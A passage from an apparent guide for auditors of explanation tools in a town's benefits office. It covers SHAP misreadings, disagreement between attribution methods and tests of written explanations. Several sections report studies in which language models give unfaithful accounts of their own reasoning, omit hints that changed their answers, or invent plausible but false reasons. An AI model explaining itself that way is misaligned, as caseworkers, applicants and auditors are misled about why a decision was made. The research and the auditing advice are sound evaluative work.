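The payslip advice needs a similar card. The engineer tested the advice by supplying a payslip and changing nothing else. A real payslip shows a wage, and if that wage differs from the one on the form, the mismatch could affect the model's output. The card could limit the advice to cases where the two wages match.

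### Three misreadings of a SHAP value

Günther and colleagues' SHAP example uses a model that predicts heart disease. A doctor looks at a 43-year-old patient whose SHAP value for age is −0.22, which means that age lowers this patient's score compared with the average. The doctor wants to know whether to trust the model's prediction, and might draw three conclusions.

**Similar patients have similar values.** A common way to check this is a dependence plot, which plots each patient's age against their SHAP value for age. In one model, most patients aged around 43 had values between −0.3 and −0.1, so this conclusion was reasonable for that model. In another, a random forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth, the 50 patients most similar to the one in question had widely scattered values. Even among patients of nearly the same age, age raised the score for some and lowered it for others.

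The patient's risk score would apparently be higher if they were ten years older, because the plot shows a value of about zero for a 53-year-old, which is higher than −0.22.

**The predicted risk rises with age.** The SHAP values climb steadily across the plot, so this looks like a general rule of the model.

The second and third conclusions can be wrong even when the values are stable. Günther and colleagues varied only the age of one patient and recorded the model's prediction. The SHAP values for age rose with age across similar patients, but this patient's prediction fell as age increased. The plot shows only age's contribution to the score, and the other contributions can change with age too. For example, the SHAP value for chest pain during exercise ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among patients who had this symptom, so it depended on something besides the symptom. Similarly, supplying the payslip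 in the payslip example also changes how much the mismatch counts.

A single SHAP value is therefore little evidence of how a complex model behaves unless the provider also guarantees stability by specifying a group of similar cases and how much each SHAP value can vary within it. The SHAP values plus a constant add up to the score, so limits on how much the values vary also limit how much the score varies. If a patient scores 0.60 and the permitted variations add up to 0.10, everyone in the group scores between 0.50 and 0.70. The doctor then knows something about how the model scores other patients in the group.

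**Additive models** allow the second and third conclusions as well. A model is additive if its score is a sum of separate parts that each depend on one feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a constant

In such a model, each SHAP value depends only on its own feature. If the SHAP value for age is 0.22 higher at 53 than at 43, a 53-year-old patient scores exactly 0.22 higher than an otherwise identical 43-year-old.

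Few complex models are additive everywhere, but a model may be nearly additive for a group of similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove that if the variance in each feature's SHAP value that is not explained by the feature's own value averages at most ε, an additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the typical error could be up to 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only when each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature.

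The doctor's card applies this test visually. It gives the patient's score, 0.565, and describes a comparison group of the 50 most similar patients. For each feature, it plots the group's SHAP values with a trend line. Two dotted lines show the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the software varies that feature for each patient in the group. If the dotted lines stay close to the trend, the doctor can use the plot as a guide to the prediction. If they are far apart, the card warns that the plot doesn't reflect how the prediction changes.

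This card is much harder to read than the loan applicant's, as Günther and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison group covers men aged 29 to 62, whom many doctors would not consider similar patients. The score is also a raw model output, not a probability, and anything above zero means "sick". If it is on the logit scale, as raw outputs of this kind of model usually are, 0.565 corresponds to about 64%. A doctor who is used to reading percentages could easily mistake 0.565 for 56.5%.

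Günther and colleagues did not test either card on users. They drew the three misreadings of each explanation from their own reasoning and earlier literature, and they leave to future work whether people make these misreadings and whether the cards help. They also argue that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act and supply material for explanations under Article 86, but this is a legal argument about a prototype. The paper does show that the misreadings are false for some models, and that a provider can often calculate which ones are safe. A caseworker can't do that calculation, so it makes sense to make the provider responsible for it.

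### How little an attribution can guarantee

Better presentation can't add information that an attribution doesn't contain. Suppose a second provider sells the town a tool that uses an additive model and gives the same application the same score and SHAP values.

| | First tool | Additive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Account mismatch only | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Missing payslip only | 0.10 | 0.32 |
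| Both signs | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SHAP value of the mismatch | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| SHAP value of the payslip | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Result once the payslip arrives | Pay | Refer |

The caseworker's screen looks identical for both tools, so the caseworker cannot tell from it which one is in use. Subtracting 0.22 gives exactly the right answer with the additive tool but the wrong decision with the first tool.

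In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average reference score, and linear means that in an additive model each feature gets credit only for its own part. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which tracks how sensitive the score is to each feature along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

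Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide whether raising a feature will raise or lower the score. Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of correct answers for the two kinds of model, those that behave one way and those that behave the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves the same result, 0.5 for each. The proof constructs pairs of models that have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways near the case being explained. It applies to flexible classes of models, including ordinary neural networks, but not to linear models.

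Increasing a feature with a positive attribution therefore may not increase the score, and a feature with an attribution of zero may still affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A caseworker who sees a score of 0 for the payslip and concludes that it had no effect makes a similar inference.

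A worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved individual features up and down by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tables, LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better, probably because they describe the model close to the case and ignore distant reference files. On the images, no method did much better than chance.

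Their remedy is to query the model directly. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to find out, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model reacts to small changes in any of ten features. The caseworker's question is far narrower and needs only one run, because it concerns a single document.

Later work has extended these limits to other methods. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the score alone does not rule out. Many explanations fail to meet even this low standard.

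| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth, even in additive models | Trees with a known limit on depth |
| Counterfactual that gives any case with a different result | Trees of unlimited depth and continuous functions | Trees with a known limit on depth |
| Counterfactual that gives the closest such case | – | All of these |

SHAP fails for deep trees because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and its scores for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can single out applicants who share none of those feature values and give them any scores without changing the first applicant's SHAP values. This holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't help.

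The closest counterfactual is informative because every case nearer to the applicant gets the same result as the applicant. But practical software searches by trial and error, so the counterfactual it finds may not be the closest. A provider that advertises "the smallest change" should be able to explain how it established that no smaller change would alter the result.

The definition is strict because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. An engineer who looks at thousands of SHAP values is usually content with what is probable, a case that Günther and colleagues leave for future research. The definition is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out very little. For example, a caseworker gains little from learning that a tree's depth is limited to 40 questions, since every real tree has some limit.

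### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom (84%) had run into this problem in their work. They were concerned about differences in the top features, the order of those features and the direction of their effects. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and towards approval under another. Nearly all of them said that the numbers from different methods aren't comparable, since LIME's are weights in a fitted formula and SHAP's are shares of the score.

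Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. The methods agreed more on tables with few features, and LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both divided the image into the same large regions. The methods tended to disagree at least as much on neural networks as on simple logistic regression.

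In a separate online study, researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers about how they resolve such conflicts, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A benefits office whose provider offers two conflicting lists of reasons would have no better way to choose between them.

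*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found disagreement that the earlier study did not cover, between repeated runs of SHAP on the same model and the same case. For the same confident credit refusal, one run gave the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three reasons, while the next gave savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

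SHAP values vary between runs because software usually estimates them from samples. Exact values take too much computation, since the formula needs 2^(d−1) sets for each feature, or 32,768 for the 16 features in this dataset. Hwang and colleagues used 100 reference cases, as SHAP's own tutorials commonly do. They found that the numerical distance between two runs can look small even when the leading reasons change. One way of condensing the reference cases made the runs more consistent, but its values could differ sharply from those based on the full data.

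A provider could also make the list identical on every run by fixing the random numbers used in the sampling. The caseworker would then always see the same three reasons, and nobody would notice that different random numbers would have given three others. An auditor should ask for at least five runs with different random numbers on the same files, and compare the top reasons shown to caseworkers. Hwang and colleagues' largest test took about 24 hours for 9,000 cases, roughly ten seconds per case, so five runs on a few hundred files are feasible.

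Attributions can also depend on the type of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between types, such as trees and linear models. If the benefits tool's provider replaces one type with another in an update, applicants could get the same decisions but different reasons. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) concludes that a stability result for one attribution method doesn't carry over to another. The auditor therefore has to repeat the stability check when the model or the method changes.

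*GRANITE* (2026) traces some disagreements between attribution methods to interactions between features and to features that vary together, and looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. In the payslip example, SHAP and LIME disagree only because the signs interact. For the additive tool, both would give 0.37 and 0.22 regardless of LIME's settings.

Agreement between methods is still weak evidence that an explanation is right. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning not to rely on a single explanation without further checks, but points out that methods that agree can also be wrong. SHAP and the first version of LIME both gave 0.22 for the payslip, and both would have misled the caseworker.

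### Experts misread these tools too

A provider may reply that SHAP is sound and users only need training. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, who had far more training than a caseworker will get. They observed 11 using either SHAP or a tool that displayed an additive model, and surveyed another 197. The data scientists relied on the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

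Kaur and colleagues (2024) later summarised several studies in which both practitioners and lay users misused such tools and trusted them too much. The explanation cards of 2026 address this problem by having the provider state the valid conclusions, so readers no longer have to work them out. This seems better than more training, but it has not yet been tested with users.

### Where the plain reading is right

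Attributions still have uses. SHAP divides a score exactly, relative to the reference it uses, so it gives a consistent answer to someone who wants to know how a score of 0.69 breaks down rather than how to change it. Günther and colleagues accept attributions as a rough guide for exploring data and finding faults in software. For example, an engineer who sees a high SHAP value for the letterhead of a debt-advice charity can remove the letterhead from a thousand files and check whether the scores change, which wastes only an afternoon if the suspicion is wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks. It also describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This removes the confusion of conflicting explanations, but it doesn't prove that the shared answer is right.

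For an additive model, the plain reading is correct if the provider shows enough of the model. A single SHAP value gives the contribution of the applicant's own rent, but not what a slightly different rent would contribute, because that contribution may change abruptly at certain amounts. Günther and colleagues could therefore prove SHAP uninformative even for additive models built from deep trees. The provider can solve this problem by drawing a curve that shows the contribution of every possible rent, which for an additive model is valid for all applicants.

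This is one argument for inherently interpretable models, which people can read without a separate explanation method. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use such models, and that explanations added to opaque ones are "misleading and often wrong". With an interpretable model, the caseworker reads the model itself, so there is no doubt about whether an explanation is faithful to it.

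The usual objection is that simple models can be less accurate. In the payslip example, the additive formula that best fits the four scores would give 0.36 to a file with only an account mismatch, so the office would check an applicant whom it now pays. A decision tree is also interpretable but need not be additive, and one with two questions reproduces the first tool's four scores exactly: if the accounts match, the score is 0.10; if they differ, it is 0.25 with a payslip and 0.69 without one. A caseworker can follow that in seconds. With ten warning signs there are 1,024 combinations, so the tree stays readable only if most of them don't matter.

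A readable model can still fail in other ways, as Amsterdam's largely additive Smart Check did. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists misread charts of an additive model as well as SHAP charts. An office should ask a provider why it needs an opaque model and compare that model's accuracy with a simple model's on the office's own past cases, but it can't assume that staff will read the simple model correctly.

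### What to show the caseworker

For the payslip file, the most useful display lists what the caseworker can ask for and what the model would advise afterwards:

| If the applicant… | The score becomes | The office would |
|---|---|---|
| sends the payslip | 25% | Pay |
| corrects the account number | 10% | Pay |

Each row takes one run of the model, and its score needs the same calibration as the score on the main screen. The provider chooses the rows from things that caseworkers can request, which excludes an applicant's age or how long they have lived in the town. A line below the table can state the limits, for example that the first row's score applies only if the wage on the payslip matches the form.

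Unlike the SHAP list, this table is an actionable explanation, because it leads the caseworker to request a document instead of opening a check. It is also close to the explanation the EU Court of Justice suggested giving people in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so the office can reuse it in the letter to the applicant, together with the rule that requires a payslip. The SHAP values can stay in the engineer's view, labelled with the reference file and the number of runs used to compute them.

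## Judging explanations the model writes in words

Caseworkers can read a sentence without training, so written reasons look like the obvious replacement for heatmaps, logits and SHAP values, which realistically nobody would read at most deployers. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, offers some support for written reasons. It compared raw SHAP values with prose that a language model wrote from them. On "sensemaking", one of the paper's criteria for how well an explanation suits human readers, the prose scored 0.79 and the SHAP values 0.27. The prose still covered factors that carried 94% of the SHAP weight.

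The objection is that a reader can't tell from a fluent sentence how it was produced. "Referred because the letter and the form give different rents" could come from software that compared the two figures, or from a language model that produced a plausible reason. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in a legal setting can look principled while hiding biased or arbitrary patterns.

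The value of a written reason therefore depends on how the provider produces it. Four methods are common, and each needs its own test.

| Text | How it is produced | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reason after the answer | The model gives its advice, then replies to the question "why?" | Change the stated cause and see whether the advice changes |
| Reasoning text | The model writes out steps before it gives its advice | Add a hint that changes the advice and see whether the text mentions it |
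| Prose from scores | A language model turns a list of SHAP values into sentences | Compare the sentences with the list |
| Description of activations | A specially trained model turns another model's internal numbers into sentences | Rebuild the numbers from the sentences, or use the sentences to predict behaviour |

### Reasons written after the answer

Suppose the provider has replaced the benefits classifier with a language model. The model outputs the advice "refer", and the software then prompts it for a reason. The model generates its reply one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in this process ensures that the reply matches the calculation behind the advice.

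*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that it partly used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but leaves out the lookup.

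An assessor can test such a reason without tracing the calculation, because removing the stated cause should change the output if that cause is real. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 of 30 responses, so the names had misled the model. A full investigation ran 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about one to two dollars.

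The equivalent test in the benefits office is to enter the same rent in the letter and the form and run the file again, several times if the model's answers vary. If the model still advises "refer", the mismatch did not decide the result. If the advice changes, the mismatch mattered, but other things may have mattered too. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured results of their edits and don't treat their own written summaries as ground truth.

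### Reasoning text written before the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can influence the answer because they become part of the model's input as it continues. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating the text as a scratchpad the model works with rather than a narrative of its reasoning. The text can include some real causes of the answer and omit others.

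To test for omissions, an assessor usually adds a hint to the input. For example, the assessor takes a file for which the model advises "pay", adds the line "a colleague thinks this one should be referred", and runs it again. If the advice changes to "refer", the line probably caused the change, and a complete reasoning text would mention it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' written reasoning gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

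Those models are now several generations old and had no special training in reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested two models with such training, using six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, which is a problem because readers trust longer explanations more.

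In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six types of hint to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Across 41,832 runs, when a hint influenced a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models mentioned an answer suggested by the user in 53.9% of cases, but an answer they had supposedly given earlier in only 35.5%. A model's family and training predicted how often it mentioned hints better than its size did, so an auditor can't assume that a larger model gives a more complete account.

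Young also searched the models' reasoning texts and final answers for keywords acknowledging the hint. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained them, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave more out. In either case, a caseworker who reads only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements. Some commercial services return only a summary of the reasoning, which may also omit a cause that the full reasoning mentions.

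Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the conclusion that such texts are unfaithful. A model performs many calculations in parallel, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave things out, and a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They applied other tests to texts that had failed the hint test. In one, they made the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the three small models they studied, at least half of the texts they could examine contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

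They also generated more explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, generating more explanations hardly raised that chance. Some omissions therefore happen by chance, while others persist across repeated attempts.

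The measurement is also uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

Whether an explanation is "incomplete" or "unfaithful" matters less to a caseworker than to researchers. A caseworker reads one explanation, not 16, and an applicant whose file was referred because of a colleague's remark needs to know about the remark. An explanation that omits it is inadequate under either label. Zaman and Srivastava's results are a good reason not to discard reasoning text altogether, but they don't make it a sufficient reason for a decision.

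Even a text that omits nothing can mislead readers about which steps were important. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models many times from each step of their reasoning and measured how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost identical. Both suggested there might be an error and proposed checking for it, but one raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, while the other had no effect. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. A caseworker looking for the decisive sentence in a page of reasoning faces the same problem.

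Developers can use reasoning text differently, by searching thousands of examples for warning signs. METR's experiments suggest that the text may contain enough information for this, though it is not always complete. Barez and colleagues also support using it for communication and monitoring, but they object to treating it as proof. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods rely on it as an account of how the model actually works, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

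### Prose written from SHAP values

Prose based on SHAP values is easier to check, because an assessor can compare it with the values. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens did this in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) for rejected cases from four datasets on credit, employment and education. They gave five language models each person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, and asked for an explanation in plain language. Another language model then extracted each explanation's claims about those features, and the researchers compared them with the original list. In a manual check of 100 explanations, the extraction was fully correct for 94.

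| Model | Correct value | Correct direction | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

A direction error presents a feature as counting against someone when it counted in their favour, or the reverse. Of these errors, 86% presented a favourable feature as a reason for the rejection. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counterintuitively lowered the predicted risk, and GPT-4o mini never described this effect correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. Readers are unlikely to notice them because they match their expectations.

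The models also invented reasons when the list contained none. In a third of the student cases, all three top features pointed towards passing, but the system still assigned remedial classes because the threshold was a 10% risk of failing. Two of the models described favourable features as problems. One explanation read "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past", although the student had never failed a class. The benefits office could easily produce the same error. An applicant who scores 35% may be checked mainly because the office checks everyone above 30%, but a language model that receives only SHAP values isn't given that threshold and has to offer another reason.

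A provider can catch many of these errors automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from a draft, compares them with the SHAP table, and sends corrections to the model that wrote the draft. The comparison follows fixed rules, so the system doesn't need a language model to generate the corrections.

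Choosing a more accurate model also helps, but it may conflict with privacy. The language model needs the applicant's details to write a coherent explanation, and a town may not want to send those details to an outside company. Smaller models that the town could run on its own computers wrote less faithful explanations in this study.

Prose that accurately reports SHAP values has the same limitations as the values. For example, "The missing payslip added 22 points to the score" correctly translates +0.22, but it would mislead the caseworker just as the number does. The assessor therefore has to check both whether the SHAP values accurately describe the model and whether the prose accurately describes the values.

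### Descriptions of a model's internal state

Researchers can also translate a model's activations, the numbers it holds partway through a calculation, into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to do this together. The first turns an activation into a short description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

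FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means predicting no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The systems for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this score measures the wrong thing. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does, just as a case number is enough to find an applicant's file but reveals nothing in it. They worry that a regulator who has read news reports about AI's "true thoughts" will treat such descriptions as testimony.

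Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report finding false details in the descriptions. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, especially those that recur at neighbouring tokens, and checking individual claims by other means. In their tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased on other models and proposed a training method that limits the increase.

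Better evidence comes from changing the description and checking whether the model's output changes too. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme to match. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but argue that they don't settle what the internal state represents.

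Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help someone predict a model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from another model and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Access to activation descriptions did not improve its predictions. Neither did access to an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations (*Activation Oracles*, 2025), or to a tool that lists active concepts. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

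Engineers can still use the descriptions as leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The team then searched the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. A caseworker can't follow up a lead this way, and an office that rents its model usually can't obtain the activations.

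### Whether everyone gets an equally good reason

Written reasons can also vary with the person they are about. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five language models to justify fixed decisions in hiring, medical triage, credit and law. Each pair of prompts differed only in the person's demographic details, mainly the name. The explanations showed statistically significant differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty.

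That result is weaker than it sounds because Veldanda measured the size of each difference but ignored its direction, so two texts that differed at random would also count as unequal. The comparisons that keep the direction are more informative. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.6 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, but this rests on only eight scenarios. Differences by race and age were not significant. Only four of the 25 directional comparisons were significant, and about one would be by chance. Nobody rated the quality of the explanations, so we can't tell from the study whether the longer ones were better.

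Van den Bulck and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they could check each explanation against the SHAP values. In data on employees, one to five years of experience counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini said it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this level of experience, so only 37% of women received an explanation that gave the correct direction for the most important feature, compared with 70% of men. GPT-4o mini made the same mistake for nearly everyone with that experience, so hiding people's sex would not have corrected it.

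Other differences came from the demographic label itself. In the law school data, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. The statement is true, but it took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' explanations covered 14.7% of the less important features when the model was given their race and 28.0% when it was not.

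No significant differences between groups remained when the researchers used the two most accurate models and withheld the protected characteristics, though with 100 cases per dataset they could have missed smaller differences. Withholding the characteristics alone did not remove the differences, and it made GPT-4o mini invent more details about women. The benefits office's auditor therefore needs to compare the explanations' error rates and wording between groups, separately from any fairness test of the decisions.

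### A bad reason and a better one

For the applicant whose letter and form give different rents, a language model might write:

> After careful analysis, several inconsistencies in the applicant's housing situation indicate an elevated risk. A thorough check is therefore advisable.

This would suit almost any housing file. It gives the caseworker no fact to verify and no reason to phone the applicant, and "elevated risk" invites the misreading that the applicant is probably lying. A better version is:

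> The letter gives a rent of 640 euros and the form gives 460. When both give the same rent, the score falls below the office's 30% threshold. You can phone the applicant or ask for the lease to check the rent. The software did not test other causes.

The caseworker can confirm the two figures on paper, and the auditor can repeat the test. The explanation's last sentence matters because the debt-advice charity's letterhead might also have raised the score. Like an explanation card, that sentence shows the reader the explanation's limits.

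Software can produce the better version without a language model by comparing the rents, running the file again and filling in a fixed template. The text is then as reliable as the test behind it. Templates cover only the situations the provider foresaw, so a provider may still want a language model for unusual files. In that case, the provider should check every text the model writes against the recorded facts and test results, and show no reason if the check fails.

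An assessor can find out most of this by asking the provider:

- Which model or template writes the text, and does it do so before or after the system reaches its result?
- What information does the writer receive? Does this include the office's threshold, or the applicant's name, sex or nationality?
- Does the caseworker see the original text, a summary or a rewritten version?
- What did the provider compare the text with, and how often was the direction of a factor wrong?
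- Did it include cases where a factor has a surprising effect, or where no factor explains the result?
- Do error rates differ between groups of applicants?
- Which versions of the models and instructions do these results apply to?

If a provider reports only that users found the explanations clear, it has shown that the text is plausible. It still has to show that the stated reason affected the result.

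## Checking the documents and whether the explanation is true of the model

An assessor can find many faults before any caseworker tries the tool. The easiest checks need only the provider's documents and a login. The assessor can then run tests that compare the model's behaviour with the explanation. Published scoring schemes don't replace these tests, because they rate explanation methods in general, not the tool the office bought.

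### Making an inventory

The assessor lists every explanation mechanism in the technical file, then logs in as a caseworker and looks for each one on the live screen. A provider's demonstration isn't enough, because it may show an engineer's view that caseworkers never see. For each mechanism, the assessor notes which of the caseworker's four questions it answers: whether to trust this result, what would change it, what to tell the applicant, and when to stop using the tool.

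Suppose the inventory for the original benefits classifier looks like this:

| Mechanism | In the technical file | On the caseworker's screen | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Yes | Yes, under "details" | None |
| Logits | Yes | Yes, under "details" | None |
| Percentage | Yes, without a calibration table | Yes | Whether to trust this result, once the provider supplies the table |
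| SHAP values | Yes, without the reference file | No, only in a log | None |
| Table of changes that would lower the score | No | No | Would answer what would change the result |
| Record of scores and outcomes | No | No | Would answer when to stop |

The attention map and the logits work as documented and appear on the screen, so a provider could truthfully tick a box marked "explains its output". But the caseworker can't act on a darkly shaded "rent" or a logit of 2.0. Showing the SHAP values on the screen wouldn't help much either, since a caseworker who subtracted +0.22 for a missing payslip would make the wrong decision.

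The assessor could add the last two rows by also starting from the questions. An assessor who starts only from the technical file can't find what the provider left out. Here, the provider supplied nothing to help the caseworker write to the applicant.

The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* includes a checklist that fits this stage, covering whether the explanation tools help staff make better-informed judgements and whether it is clear who in the organisation is responsible for validating explainability. The town's auditor can write that person's name at the top of the inventory. If nobody can supply a name, the auditor can record that as a finding before running any tests.

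### Reviewing the instructions for use

The instructions can leave something out or state it in words the caseworker can't follow, so the assessor reads them twice, once to check for each fault.

The ten-item checklist by Sarpong and Commey is a good starting point for checking whether the documents are complete, although they wrote it for research papers and present it as a proposal, not a standard. It covers what the attribution explains, how the software calculated it, and what evidence supports it. They fill it in for a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 columns of data. In the table below, the middle column comes from their example, and the right-hand column shows what an assessor could ask the provider to tell the person using the tool.

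| Item | Entry for the credit model | Sentence for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Probability of default | "This list explains the risk score, not the bank's decision." |
| Reference | 1,000 records from the training data | "The list compares this customer with 1,000 past customers." |
| Sampling error | None, because the calculation is exact | "Running the list again gives the same numbers." |
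| Known weakness | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71) | "Income and debt ratio overlap, so don't read either figure alone." |
| Check with random weights | Passed | None. This belongs in the technical file. |

The provider needs to write both the middle and right-hand columns. The entries in the middle column are complete, but a loan officer couldn't use them. A manual with only the right-hand column would be readable, but an auditor couldn't reproduce the list from it.

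The assessor should also search the manual for statements that no standard attribution method supports by itself. Sarpong and Commey found three kinds in published work: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that it matters more in the real world than another feature. In the benefits manual, these might read "the rent caused the referral", "supplying the payslip lowers the score by 22 points" and "rent errors are the main cause of irregular claims". All three are in plain language, so a reviewer who checked only readability would pass them.

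The ICO's checklist adds that organisations using an opaque model should recognise that an explanation tool won't give a full picture, and convey this clearly to staff and the people affected. A line under the list, such as "The software did not test other causes", is more likely to reach the caseworker than a general disclaimer on page 40, though the disclaimer would technically satisfy the checklist item.

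To test for plain language, the assessor marks every term that a new caseworker wouldn't know and checks whether the manual explains it where it first appears. This catches unfamiliar terms such as "interventional baseline" but is more likely to miss familiar words such as "risk", which many people will take to mean fraud, so a desk review can't replace asking caseworkers.

### Removing the features named as important

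If an explanation ranks features correctly, removing the top ones should change the score more than removing others. To test this, the assessor replaces the features one at a time in the order the explanation gives, runs the model after each step, and repeats the process in random orders as a control.

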